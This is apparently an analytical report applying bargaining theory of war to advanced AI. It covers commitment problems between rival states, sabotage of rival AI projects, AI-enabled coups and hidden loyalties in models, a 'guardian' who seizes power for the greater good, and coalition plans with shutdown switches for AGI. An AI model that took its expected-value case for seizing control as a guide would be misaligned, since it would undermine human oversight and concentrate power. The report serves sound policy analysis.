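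This result assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely and that neither likes gambling with its survival. Someone who sees no value in achieving half of a blueprint doesn't fit that assumption. Fearon compares leaders who welcome such gambles to compulsive gamblers and thinks there have been few of them, possibly including Hitler.

Fearon's result is awkward for Drexler. If a bargain that both sides prefer to war nearly always exists already, small gains from cooperating may not be why rivals fight. Abundance can widen the range of such bargains, but it will not prevent a war if something else stops the sides from agreeing on one.

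### Why the sides may not find it

One obstacle is private information. If A and B are each certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. In this example, no division works once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%, because each then demands more than half.

The two sides could share what they know, but each has reason to mislead the other. A government that seems stronger or more determined than it is will get better terms, and one that explains how it would win gives its rival time to prepare. Fearon thinks perfectly rational leaders with the same information would agree on each side's chances of winning, though real leaders may disagree simply because wars are complicated. He knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness during a crisis led a leader to lower his estimate of his own side's chances.

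AI makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, notes that satellites can show how many data centres a country has but not which algorithms run inside them. OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep uncertainty about the technology, which left room for incompatible views of how it would affect security. Drexler hopes that uncertainty will discourage governments from betting on victory. It should discourage governments that admit they are uncertain, but it also allows two overconfident governments to each believe that they are ahead of the other.

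Indivisible stakes are another possible obstacle. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over that throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this explanation weaker, because the loser could receive money or concessions on another issue, or the sides could draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A lottery, for instance, works only if the loser accepts the result.

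### Promises that a stronger rival won't keep

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would benefit all sides but fails because at least one side can't be trusted to keep it later. Fearon illustrates one form of it with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace, and misplaced trust could be fatal.

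Another form arises when power is shifting. Suppose A and B have 100 units of wealth to divide this year and will have 1,000 next year, when advanced AI arrives. They are equally strong today, but A's AI programme is ahead, and next year A would have a 90% chance of winning a war. War costs each side 50 units, and the winner takes everything produced in both years.

If B attacks now, it can expect half of 1,100, minus 50 for the cost of war, which is 500. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth only 10% of 1,000, minus the same 50, which is 50, so A will have no reason to offer B much more than that. Even if A hands over all of this year's wealth to keep the peace, B ends up with about 150.

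| What happens | A can expect | B can expect |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks this year | 500 | 500 |
| A promises an even split and keeps the promise | 550 | 550 |
| A gives B all of this year's wealth, then uses its new strength | about 950 | about 150 |

Both sides prefer the even split to war, and both know it. But once A is strong, it would have to hand over at least 450 to keep its promise, when 50 would be enough to prevent a war. B can foresee that A would break the promise, so it attacks before A becomes strong. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

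Growth causes the war in this example. If next year's wealth were also 100, attacking now would be worth 50 to B (half of 200, minus 50), and A could buy peace by giving B this year's 100. When next year brings 1,000, almost all the wealth comes later, and A can't pay B for it in advance. Expected abundance can therefore make a commitment problem worse.

The prospect of war destroying the abundance can also help prevent an attack, as it did in the break-even calculations. B would stop attacking if war wiped out more than 70% of next year's wealth. B might also settle for 50 if it had no use for more, but it gets even that much only because it can still fight. If A became certain to win, B would depend entirely on A's goodwill.

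Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doubts that this fear of Russia's growth caused the First World War by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it probably made them more willing to take the risk.

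Concessions can create the same difficulty. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Similarly, a government that gave up AI chips to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next.

### The last scramble

Critics of arguments from abundance have warned of a last scramble for position, and the LessWrong post gives a strategic reason to expect one. It puts the chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain too large a lead for anyone to constrain it at above 50%. That country would then keep its earlier treaties only if it wanted to. Rivals who would gladly share in the abundance might still prefer to attack first, because they could not be sure of getting a share.

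The 50% is one writer's estimate, and a strong motive for preventive war does not always lead to one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear arsenals. Governments might also scramble without going to war, by rushing to buy up chips or claim resources and cutting corners on safety to finish first.

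Experts disagree about when the danger will be greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether it lies mainly in the ambiguous period before AI reaches human level or in the race itself.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment that rivals would race to reach first. He also expects scientific discoveries to take years to turn into usable products. He therefore thinks neither the United States nor China would suddenly be at the other's mercy. Fearon's model partly supports him, because in it the declining side attacks only if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to the damage a war would do. If power shifts slowly, the sides can also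 adjust their bargain as they go. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter as much as the facts, and that a single clear threshold would change his analysis.

Drexler's argument that abundance makes greed pointless works best if leaders treat the whole expansion as one huge decision, but commitment problems are mildest if the expansion comes in many small steps, with time to respond to each. A sudden leap would give leaders more to gain by cooperating but less reason to believe each other's promises.

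### Drexler's answer

Abundance does not remove rivals' insecurity, so Drexler proposes defensive stability, in which each side can protect itself without threatening the others. He builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states have most to fear from each other when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to change both conditions. Automated industry could produce defensive systems in enormous numbers, and better verification could confirm that they are only defensive.

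Fearon's model shows why this would help. In the $100 example, attacking first may bring an advantage or a disadvantage. A split is stable only if it gives each side at least as much as it could expect from a surprise attack.

| Attacker's chance of winning | Value of attacking first | Stable shares for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $55 | None |
| 60% | $40 | $40 to $60 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 to $70 |
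| 30% | $10 | $10 to $90 |

If a surprise attack has a 75% chance of winning, each side needs at least $55 to stay peaceful, and there isn't enough money for both. When defence has the advantage, even a very unequal split is safe. Defences therefore let a bargain last without anyone to enforce it, which abundance alone can't do.

The defences would have to work against weapons that nobody has invented yet. Drexler answers that advanced AI can thwart anything if it is in the right place beforehand. That may be true of a known threat, such as someone trying to order the genes of a dangerous virus, but it is far less certain when the attacker has equally capable AI and can choose the time and place.

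Timing also makes cooperation harder, because rivals would have to get through the most dangerous years before their best protection was ready. Drexler expects AI to provide provably secure software first, followed by verification, greater productive capacity, and the ability to design and deploy new systems at scale. Large-scale defence comes last because it depends on all the others. He notes that very rapid progress could compress the sequence, which would shorten the dangerous period but also leave less time to negotiate.

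To confirm that a rival's weapons are defensive, inspectors must learn something about them, but generals are reluctant to reveal secrets to an enemy. Drexler proposes structured transparency, which means revealing only what verification needs. According to a summary of Drexler's *Security without dystopia* (2024), states could use it to give each other verifiable assurances about their military capabilities. The tools include automatic redaction, limits on which questions inspectors may ask and how often, and permissions that several parties must grant together. For example, a system might confirm that a factory makes only interceptors without disclosing how they work. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches, similarly suggests that secure AI intermediaries could let parties use sensitive information in a negotiation without showing it to each other.

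Plan A, the proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI, goes much further. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes its central mechanism, an agreement that each side may see all of the other's AI research. This would be simpler to check than partial disclosure, since any hidden project would be a violation. It would also help the side that is behind to catch up, which reduces its reason to attack. But the leader would have to give up its lead, and full access might expose weaknesses that an enemy could use. Fearon notes that rising powers have sometimes accepted something comparable. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains.

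Transparency is a good remedy for problems caused by private information, but it only partly solves commitment problems. In the two-year bargain example, B attacks because it knows exactly how strong A will become. The LessWrong post likewise warns that learning more about a rival's AI might make a country more frightened. Inspections help with commitment if they reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond.

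### Pressure towards a better deal

One government may see that defensive stability is possible while the other still expects to win. In that case, Drexler suggests coercive cooperation, which means pressuring the rival towards a deal that benefits both. He thinks the rival would resist because it doesn't know about the option, its military institutions are built around winning, and it fears that the other side would exploit any concession.

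Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. "If you invade us, we will defend ourselves" is a warning, because the speaker would do it anyway. "If you invade our ally, we will use nuclear weapons" is a threat, and the enemy may doubt that the speaker would carry it out, given how much the speaker would suffer. Drexler would warn a rival that an uncontrolled arms race could destroy them both. This warning is credible because the danger does not depend on anyone choosing to inflict a punishment.

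To a rival, though, coercive cooperation may look like ordinary coercion. The government giving the warning is also building the weapons that make it true, and will probably propose terms that suit itself. Drexler adds that if a rival understood mutual security and still refused it, the refusal could signal hostile intent and justify further arming. But a rival might refuse because it distrusted the inspections or thought the terms were unfair, and further arming would then confirm its suspicions.

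### What the payoffs imply

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler uses stylised scores to summarise the choice facing two great powers. Each can cooperate in building a stable defence or seek dominance.

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 95, B 95 | A −100, B 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | A 100, B −100 | Either side might get 100 or −100 |

An even contest for dominance is a much worse bet than cooperation, with an average value of 0 rather than 95. If A's chance of winning is p, the contest is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) to A, which exceeds 95 only when p is above 97.5%.

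But the bargain is hard to keep. If B has disarmed and A can be sure of defeating it, A gets 100 by seizing dominance and only 95 by keeping its word. If B is secretly seeking dominance, A gets −100 by cooperating but an average of zero by competing on even terms. So each side does better by seeking dominance, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

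Drexler writes that states with mutual confidence and good information would choose to cooperate. But by the scores he assigns, a state confident that its rival will disarm is still tempted to betray it, because betrayal is then safe. That temptation is small, at 5 points, whereas a state that cooperates alone loses 100. Defences matter mainly because they remove the fear of that loss.

They also have to make a surprise bid risky. How risky it is depends on what happens to a government that tries and fails, and on how much that government values winning.

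| Value of victory | Value of a failed bid | Chance of success needed to justify the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | −100 | 65% |
| 200 | 50 | 30% |

On Drexler's original scores, a 3% chance of failure is enough to deter a surprise bid. If victory is worth twice as much to a leader who hates the enemy, and failure leaves the country shaken but intact, the defences must defeat the bid more than 70% of the time. If both sides went back to cooperating after a failed bid, even a bid with a small chance of success would be worth making. A stable agreement therefore needs defences that are likely to work and a penalty that the other parties are willing to impose.

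### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose another way to deter bids for dominance. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Since every state can foresee this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers, and they believe it already describes relations between the leading states.

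The proposal avoids part of the commitment problem. B doesn't need to trust A's promise to share next year if it can stop A from becoming dominant this year. But this works only while A's project remains vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore discourage states from fortifying their largest AI data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Drexler instead wants each side to feel safe because its defences work.

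Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for when to act. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. He and two RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first.

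Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to reduce the risk of mistakes. States would agree in advance on how they would escalate, and AI inspectors could report whether a facility was building a dangerous system without revealing anything else. They don't think the standoff is permanent, because states that want the benefits of better AI would have reason to accept verification.

Mazarr instead proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while keeping up with each other's progress and making their own societies and computing systems harder to disable. He concedes that promises alone would not be enough, because the two sides trust each other too little. His plan is safer than sabotage if power shifts gradually. If one side could leap ahead, well-protected data centres would make that side harder to stop, and its rival might decide to attack before the protection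 was complete.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

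In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

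These steps do more to prevent accidents and misunderstandings than to solve commitment problems. A direct channel could stop a government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but it can't bind either country to share power or wealth later. Both governments are still trying to get ahead. Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips the same week as the summit. This could strengthen China's fear of falling permanently behind. Still, an agreement on verification would have to begin with officials talking regularly, and they now have a forum for that.

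### Seizing power from inside a state

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that bears all the losses from its wars. He acknowledges that real leaders may enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, and considers this very important in practice. This division matters even more when a leader wants to take over his own country. Two governments could sign a deal that made both nations richer, and one of their leaders could still use AI to make himself a dictator.

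Within a functioning state, courts and police enforce agreements. A coup succeeds by capturing or disabling that enforcement. Plotters who need helpers face their own commitment problem. A future dictator can promise each general a share of power, but the generals know he may no longer need them once he is secure. Soldiers may also refuse to take part. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days after units declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

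In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove these obstacles, even in established democracies. A few officials or executives could replace human helpers with loyal AI systems, and could also have sole access to capabilities that no one else could match. Plotters would then need to persuade fewer people and make fewer promises.

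Suppose that each helper in a plot has a 99% chance of staying loyal and keeping the secret, independently of the others, and that the plot fails if even one does not. The chance that all of them stay loyal and keep the secret is about one in 23,000 with 1,000 helpers, 37% with 100, and 90% with 10. The small group with logarithmic utility in the earlier example needed a 25% chance of success, so it would give up on a plot that required 1,000 people but might attempt one that required 100. Real plots can fail for many other reasons, and helpers often wait to see what others do, but reducing the number of people needed removes one of the strongest protections against such plots.

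The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement shows how little one person's approval may protect against a coup. Human control makes no difference if the person approving an operation is the one attempting the coup. Protection comes from requiring the consent of several people who answer to different institutions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers check their systems for hidden loyalties and give several groups access to their most capable models. They also recommend that governments strengthen oversight and buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Like defences between states, these measures make a surprise bid for power less likely to succeed and easier to detect.

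International rivalry works against Paretotopian and viatopian goals. A government that fears losing a race has reason to gather its best researchers and chips into one secret project, which would give a few people access to capabilities that legislators and judges cannot examine. An agreement between rival states that included inspections could ease that pressure, especially if the findings also went to each country's legislature and courts. If only the two leaders received the findings, they would know what the other side was building, but their citizens would not.

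## Does aiming at an intermediate state restrain power or justify taking it?

Someone who wants power to improve the world has to compare the society she would build with the one others would probably build without her. If she expects things to go well anyway, she has little reason to take control. Viatopia could restrain her by improving the future she expects if she leaves others alone. It could also tempt her to take control if she concludes that humanity will reach viatopia only with her in charge.

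### Confidence in a blueprint

The following model is this report's own simplification. An actor has a blueprint and believes with probability c that it is the right one. Her chance of seizing control is p. If she doesn't try, she expects a default future worth a fraction f of the best one. Failure is worth nothing, and neither is success with the wrong blueprint. An attempt to seize control is then worth p × c, and it pays when:

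p × c > f

Her break-even probability is therefore f ÷ c. If c is no higher than f, she has nothing to gain from the attempt, even if she is certain to succeed.

The first row of the table sets f at 0.1, MacAskill's illustrative figure for a future in which humanity survives.

| Value of the default future (f) | Threshold if certain (c = 1) | c = 0.6 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | Never pays |
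| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.83 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

When the default future is worth 0.1, someone certain of their vision will try to take power if the chance of success is above 10%, while someone only 10% confident in theirs will never try. A viatopia is worth at least 0.5 by MacAskill's formula. Expecting one would deter anyone who is at most 50% confident, and someone certain would need a chance of success above 50%.

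An attractive description of viatopia does little to restrain the actor unless she also believes the world has a credible route to it. If she sees a 25% chance of reaching a viatopia worth 0.5, and otherwise expects a future worth 0.1, her f is only 0.2.

She also measures f by her own values. Suppose a man thinks that only a world united in his faith is worth anything, and expects free debate to draw people away from it. He might value a tolerant, reflective society at 0.02, no matter how highly MacAskill's well-informed observer rated it. If he were 90% confident in his faith, he would attempt a takeover that had only a 3% chance of success.

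MacAskill's belief that most futures fall far short of the best can make taking control more tempting. Someone who is certain of her blueprint, but thinks ordinary progress will achieve 80% of what is possible, needs an 80% chance of success to justify taking control. If MacAskill persuades her that ordinary progress will achieve only 10%, she needs little more than a 10% chance. His argument should also make her doubt her blueprint, because the future she is aiming for would probably fall far short too. The danger is that she may apply the argument to everyone else's plans but not to her own.

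In the model, failure is very bad. If a failed attempt instead left the world half as good as the default, the true believer's threshold in the first row would fall from 10% to about 5%.

### The guardian

Doubt about blueprints does not restrain someone who wants to take power to keep everyone's options open. Imagine a general who has no ideal society in mind but thinks the world is heading for a future worth 0.1. She believes it could reach a viatopia worth 0.5 if she took control, removed the worst dangers and then handed power back. Let p be the probability that her attempt succeeds and h the probability that she then hands power back, and suppose the future is worth nothing if either fails to happen. The attempt has a higher expected value than leaving things alone when p × h × 0.5 is greater than 0.1, which means p × h must be greater than 0.2.

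If she is 90% sure of her own good intentions, a 23% chance of success is enough, but if she is 20% sure or less, even certain success is not. The chance she needs also depends on whether she thinks anyone else can do the job. If the world had an even chance of reaching viatopia without her, the default would be worth 0.3, and she would need a 67% chance of success.

The conditions for viatopia can be used to justify taking power, because somebody has to stop people from building bioweapons, claiming distant stars before humanity has decided who should own them, or overthrowing the institutions that protect debate. Arrangements that let many communities live by their own values have the same problem. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that guaranteeing people's freedom to leave any community requires an authority that can overrule every community and that nobody is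 free to leave.

MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours several reasons to think that h would be low. People do not reach supreme power at random, and the leaders of past dictatorships include Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He also thinks that people improve their values mainly through dealing with others, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the powerful stop hearing the objections that would improve their ideas. Wiblin also observed that an all-powerful ruler could end open debate at any time.

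These are good reasons for others to distrust a guardian, but she may not apply them to herself, and some of MacAskill's own advice could encourage her. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he recommends empowering responsible actors, meaning cooperative, humble and competent people who do not seek power for themselves. He has in mind ordinary choices such as which company to work for or whom to vote for. But a founder who sees himself as the responsible one could read this advice as a reason to get ahead of his rivals.

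How much concentration of power people will tolerate depends on what they fear most. According to *Mapping Positive Visions*, those who worry about extreme misuse of technology accept more concentration, while those who worry about lock-in prefer to spread power widely, even if that causes some chaos. Two people who agree about viatopia could therefore still disagree about whether to support someone taking power.

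### Making the world safe first

The long reflection shows how hard it is to avoid relying on a guardian. Making humanity safe enough to reflect may require some of the irreversible decisions people were supposed to postpone. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker gives the example of nuclear war, since ending the risk might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

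The pause would be hard to maintain. If the first group to settle the galaxy could gain enormously, each group would have reason to leave before the others, and Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop them. MacAskill once imagined a 10,000-year period of reflection, which would require some 500 generations to sacrifice for descendants they would never meet. People might be more patient if they lived long enough to see the end of it, but whether to extend human life that far is another question they were meant to postpone.

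Stocker goes too far in suggesting that nobody could expect the pause to last if breaking it were known to be selfishly rational. Groups that want to break an agreement often don't, because others would notice and respond. But the first part of the argument is strong, particularly against a very long reflection. If humanity reduced the risk of extinction to 1% per century, it would have a 99% chance of surviving a one-century reflection but only a 37% chance of surviving a 10,000-year one. A long pause therefore requires almost perfect safety, which probably means drastic political change, while a short one can rely on weapons inspections and other measures that governments can later reverse.

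The economist Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objected more broadly that similar small choices by many people can add up, without any major decision, to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse within a few decades. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for instance, but rebuilding them now would take generations. Hanson argued that preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government".

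He also expected that people living through the pause would grow used to a static world of debate about values, and that many would come to see it as ideal.

Hanson's objection is convincing against a freeze on everything that is hard to reverse, but weaker against a ban on a few specific acts, which would let ordinary life keep changing. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours one such ban, on settling other star systems before 2100. Later ships may be unable to overtake early ones, so whoever leaves first could keep the resources they reach. He calls this kind of rule "lock-out", because people make a firm decision now to leave a larger one open.

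A ban on interstellar launches would be easier to police than a ban on social change, since few organisations could build the ships. An enforcer would still have to inspect the launch sites and be strong enough to stop a powerful state. Somebody would also have to decide which actions are irreversible enough to ban. People could undo almost anything short of extinction if they were willing to devote enough resources to it, so "irreversible" has no obvious boundary, and the enforcer could keep adding to the list of banned actions.

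### Who ends the reflection?

A society that postpones its biggest decisions needs a way to stop postponing them. Hanson warned that if ending the period of reflection required near-unanimous agreement, a small group could block it, and the regime might continue forever. If a bare majority were enough, a temporary majority could end it early and commit everybody to its own plan. *Mapping Positive Visions* leaves open how the period should end and suggests that the answer may require institutions nobody yet knows how to build.

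Officials who enforced the pause would have a reason to prolong it, because they would lose their authority when it ended. Stocker wonders whether participants in a successful 10,000-year philosophy project would ever want it to stop. If they didn't, the intermediate state would become permanent, although nobody had chosen it as the final goal.

MacAskill has suggested that a panel of experts decide when the intelligence explosion has begun. It might include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and perhaps some sceptics. Such a panel could do that job fairly well, because it could examine evidence such as how fast AI is improving. A panel deciding whether humanity has finished thinking about what matters would have no comparable evidence, and its members would probably disagree for the same reasons as everyone else.

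Setting a date in advance avoids the question of who decides. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The essay adds that future laws might expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. If digital minds thought a hundred times faster than people, a twenty-year law would bind them for the equivalent of 2,000 years.

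Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, shows that temporary rules can work. Its members began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join a project led by the United States. After five years they started to negotiate permanent agreements, which came into force four years later.

Parties can also exploit expiry dates, and how they do so depends on what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. If the old rules lapse, the party best placed to exploit their absence has reason to block renewal. For example, if rules for asteroid mining expired unless every government renewed them, a company with ships ready to launch could escape them by persuading its own government to refuse. If the old rules stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, whoever benefits from them has reason to stall. An expiry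 date therefore restrains a powerful party only if that party still needs the others when the date arrives. The United States needed partners to run a global satellite network, but a country with superintelligence might not need any.

Instead of making rules expire, people can make them difficult but possible to amend. The United States Constitution has changed 27 times, and most of those changes would have been impossible without broad agreement. Yet it also forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The founders agreed to this because they needed the small states to join, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California.

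### A coalition that might govern the world

A guardian could also emerge without a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen after a project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project must decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board would then be a world government in practice, whatever its members had intended, and it alone would decide whether to give power back.

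How likely one project is to dominate depends on the speed of AI progress. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his colleague Tom Davidson and others expect, as their best guess, roughly five years of progress in one year, but give perhaps a 10–20% chance to a much larger leap. Slower progress leaves other governments more time to stop the project.

Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for having several democratic governments develop AGI together, under temporary rules. It thinks avoiding one-man rule matters more than including every country. Going from one ruler to 100 million people with representation multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten or twenty. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or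 the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

The comparison of multiples is a fair argument against dictatorship. It is a weaker argument for leaving out most of humanity, because it gives the first few hundred million people much more weight than the billions who come after them. Forethought concedes elsewhere that the narrow membership is unjust and defends it mainly as the only version that may be feasible.

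Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works out the details and calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI". There would be nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train very large AI models outside the project without its approval. Votes would follow shares in the project, divided like this:

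| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train the largest models | 10% |
| Other investors, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including what values the AI should have, when to release it, and how to amend or enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. Nobody could reach two-thirds without the United States, so it could veto any amendment that reduced its share and any attempt to enforce the treaty against it. The shares are fixed so that no country can gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair as populations change.

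The plan also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The attached draft treaty omits this condition and mentions only the two-thirds of votes. The omission could matter a great deal because companies may buy shares but do not get votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5% of the vote, which is enough to make every decision alone.

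The physical safeguards may protect the smaller members better than their votes do. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that six of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. These measures directly reduce p, the chance that one member could succeed in taking over. But they have to work even against the United States government, which controls the territory where the other half of the computing capacity is located.

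MacAskill conceded to 80,000 Hours that there is a "huge tension" between this plan and his worries about concentrated power. He strongly prefers the coalition to an American government project but is unsure whether it would be better than regulated private companies. He mainly argues that any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to do so together. All five would also want an AI that refuses to help anyone stage a coup in any of them.

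Suppose each of five democracies has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is about one in 3,000, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. But democracies can fail together, for example in a war or a depression, so one in 3,000 is probably too low. And if the one that failed held 52% of the votes, the other four could not outvote it.

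Countries outside the coalition would also have reason for alarm. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to make them more likely to steal AI models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. Under the plan, the coalition would therefore promise them a share of the profits, access to some AI systems and respect for their sovereignty. These promises have the same commitment problem that makes rising powers hard to trust, because the coalition might no longer need to keep its word once it had superintelligence.

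Forethought published these papers as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a smaller proposal that would create no permanent body. When AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties for the period ahead. This would give nobody a new monopoly, but it would leave the leading country as strong as before, and Forethought is unsure how anyone would enforce the treaties.

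### Who writes the AI's rules?

If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with a coup, what those systems will refuse to do becomes one of the main limits on power. Developers currently decide what their systems will refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of it, with contributions from other people and several Claude models.

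Anthropic has placed the text of Claude's constitution in the public domain, so outsiders can read it, criticise it, copy it for their own systems and see when the company changes it. But this doesn't give them a vote on it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks how and when Anthropic will amend the document, and notes that the American constitution's power comes from people's respect for it. A company that can rewrite its AI's rules whenever it likes can correct mistakes quickly, but it can also remove a rule that gets in its way.

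Anthropic has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit its constitution, and it intends to keep evaluating how those models can meet the constitution's core objectives. Such exceptions are sensible for a narrow technical tool. But if developers made similar exceptions for military or intelligence systems, the rules would be weakest in the systems whose help someone trying to seize power would most need.

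Under the Forethought plan, changing the AI's basic values would be a major decision for the member countries. The draft treaty gives the example of a rule against loyalty to any single country or person. Treating changes this way would make the rule harder to remove, but it would also make a mistake in the rule harder to correct. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers revise most of the text freely but require outside consent for changes to the parts that limit their own power.

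### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

Powerful people may accept limits more readily while they don't yet know who will win. For example, three equally matched rivals might each be certain of a different blueprint and have a one-in-three chance of taking control. All three will try to seize it if the default future is worth 0.1 to them, but none will if they can agree on a viatopia that each values at 0.5.

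Viatopia has an advantage over a blueprint in such talks because nobody has to give up a religion or a political philosophy to support it. Governments, companies and the public can each back it for their own reasons. Its supporters can also prepare several detailed versions in advance, which would give leaders in a crisis plans to compare and a reason not to rush into the first one they are offered.

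However, broad support can hide disagreement. One government may sign because it expects open debate to vindicate its values, and another because it expects to control the debate. The strongest parties will also demand favourable terms, such as the 52% share for the United States. If the terms mostly give them what they would have taken anyway, they give up little by signing, and the agreement does little to restrain them.

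The agreement also has to hold when the odds change. Suppose one of the three rivals pulls ahead and now has an 80% chance of taking control. Viatopia is still worth 0.5 to her, but trying to take control is now worth 0.8, so she will break the agreement. If the others can shut down her data centres, and this cuts her chance to 40%, keeping the agreement is better for her. Early support for viatopia is therefore most useful if the parties use it to install such safeguards while they all still want protection from each other.

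## Will reflection bring rival values together?

A viatopia lets people decide later what the best future would be. Waiting would resolve their disagreement if well-informed reflection would eventually lead everyone to the same values. But if reflection leaves people as far apart as before, they will return to the dispute with much more powerful technology.

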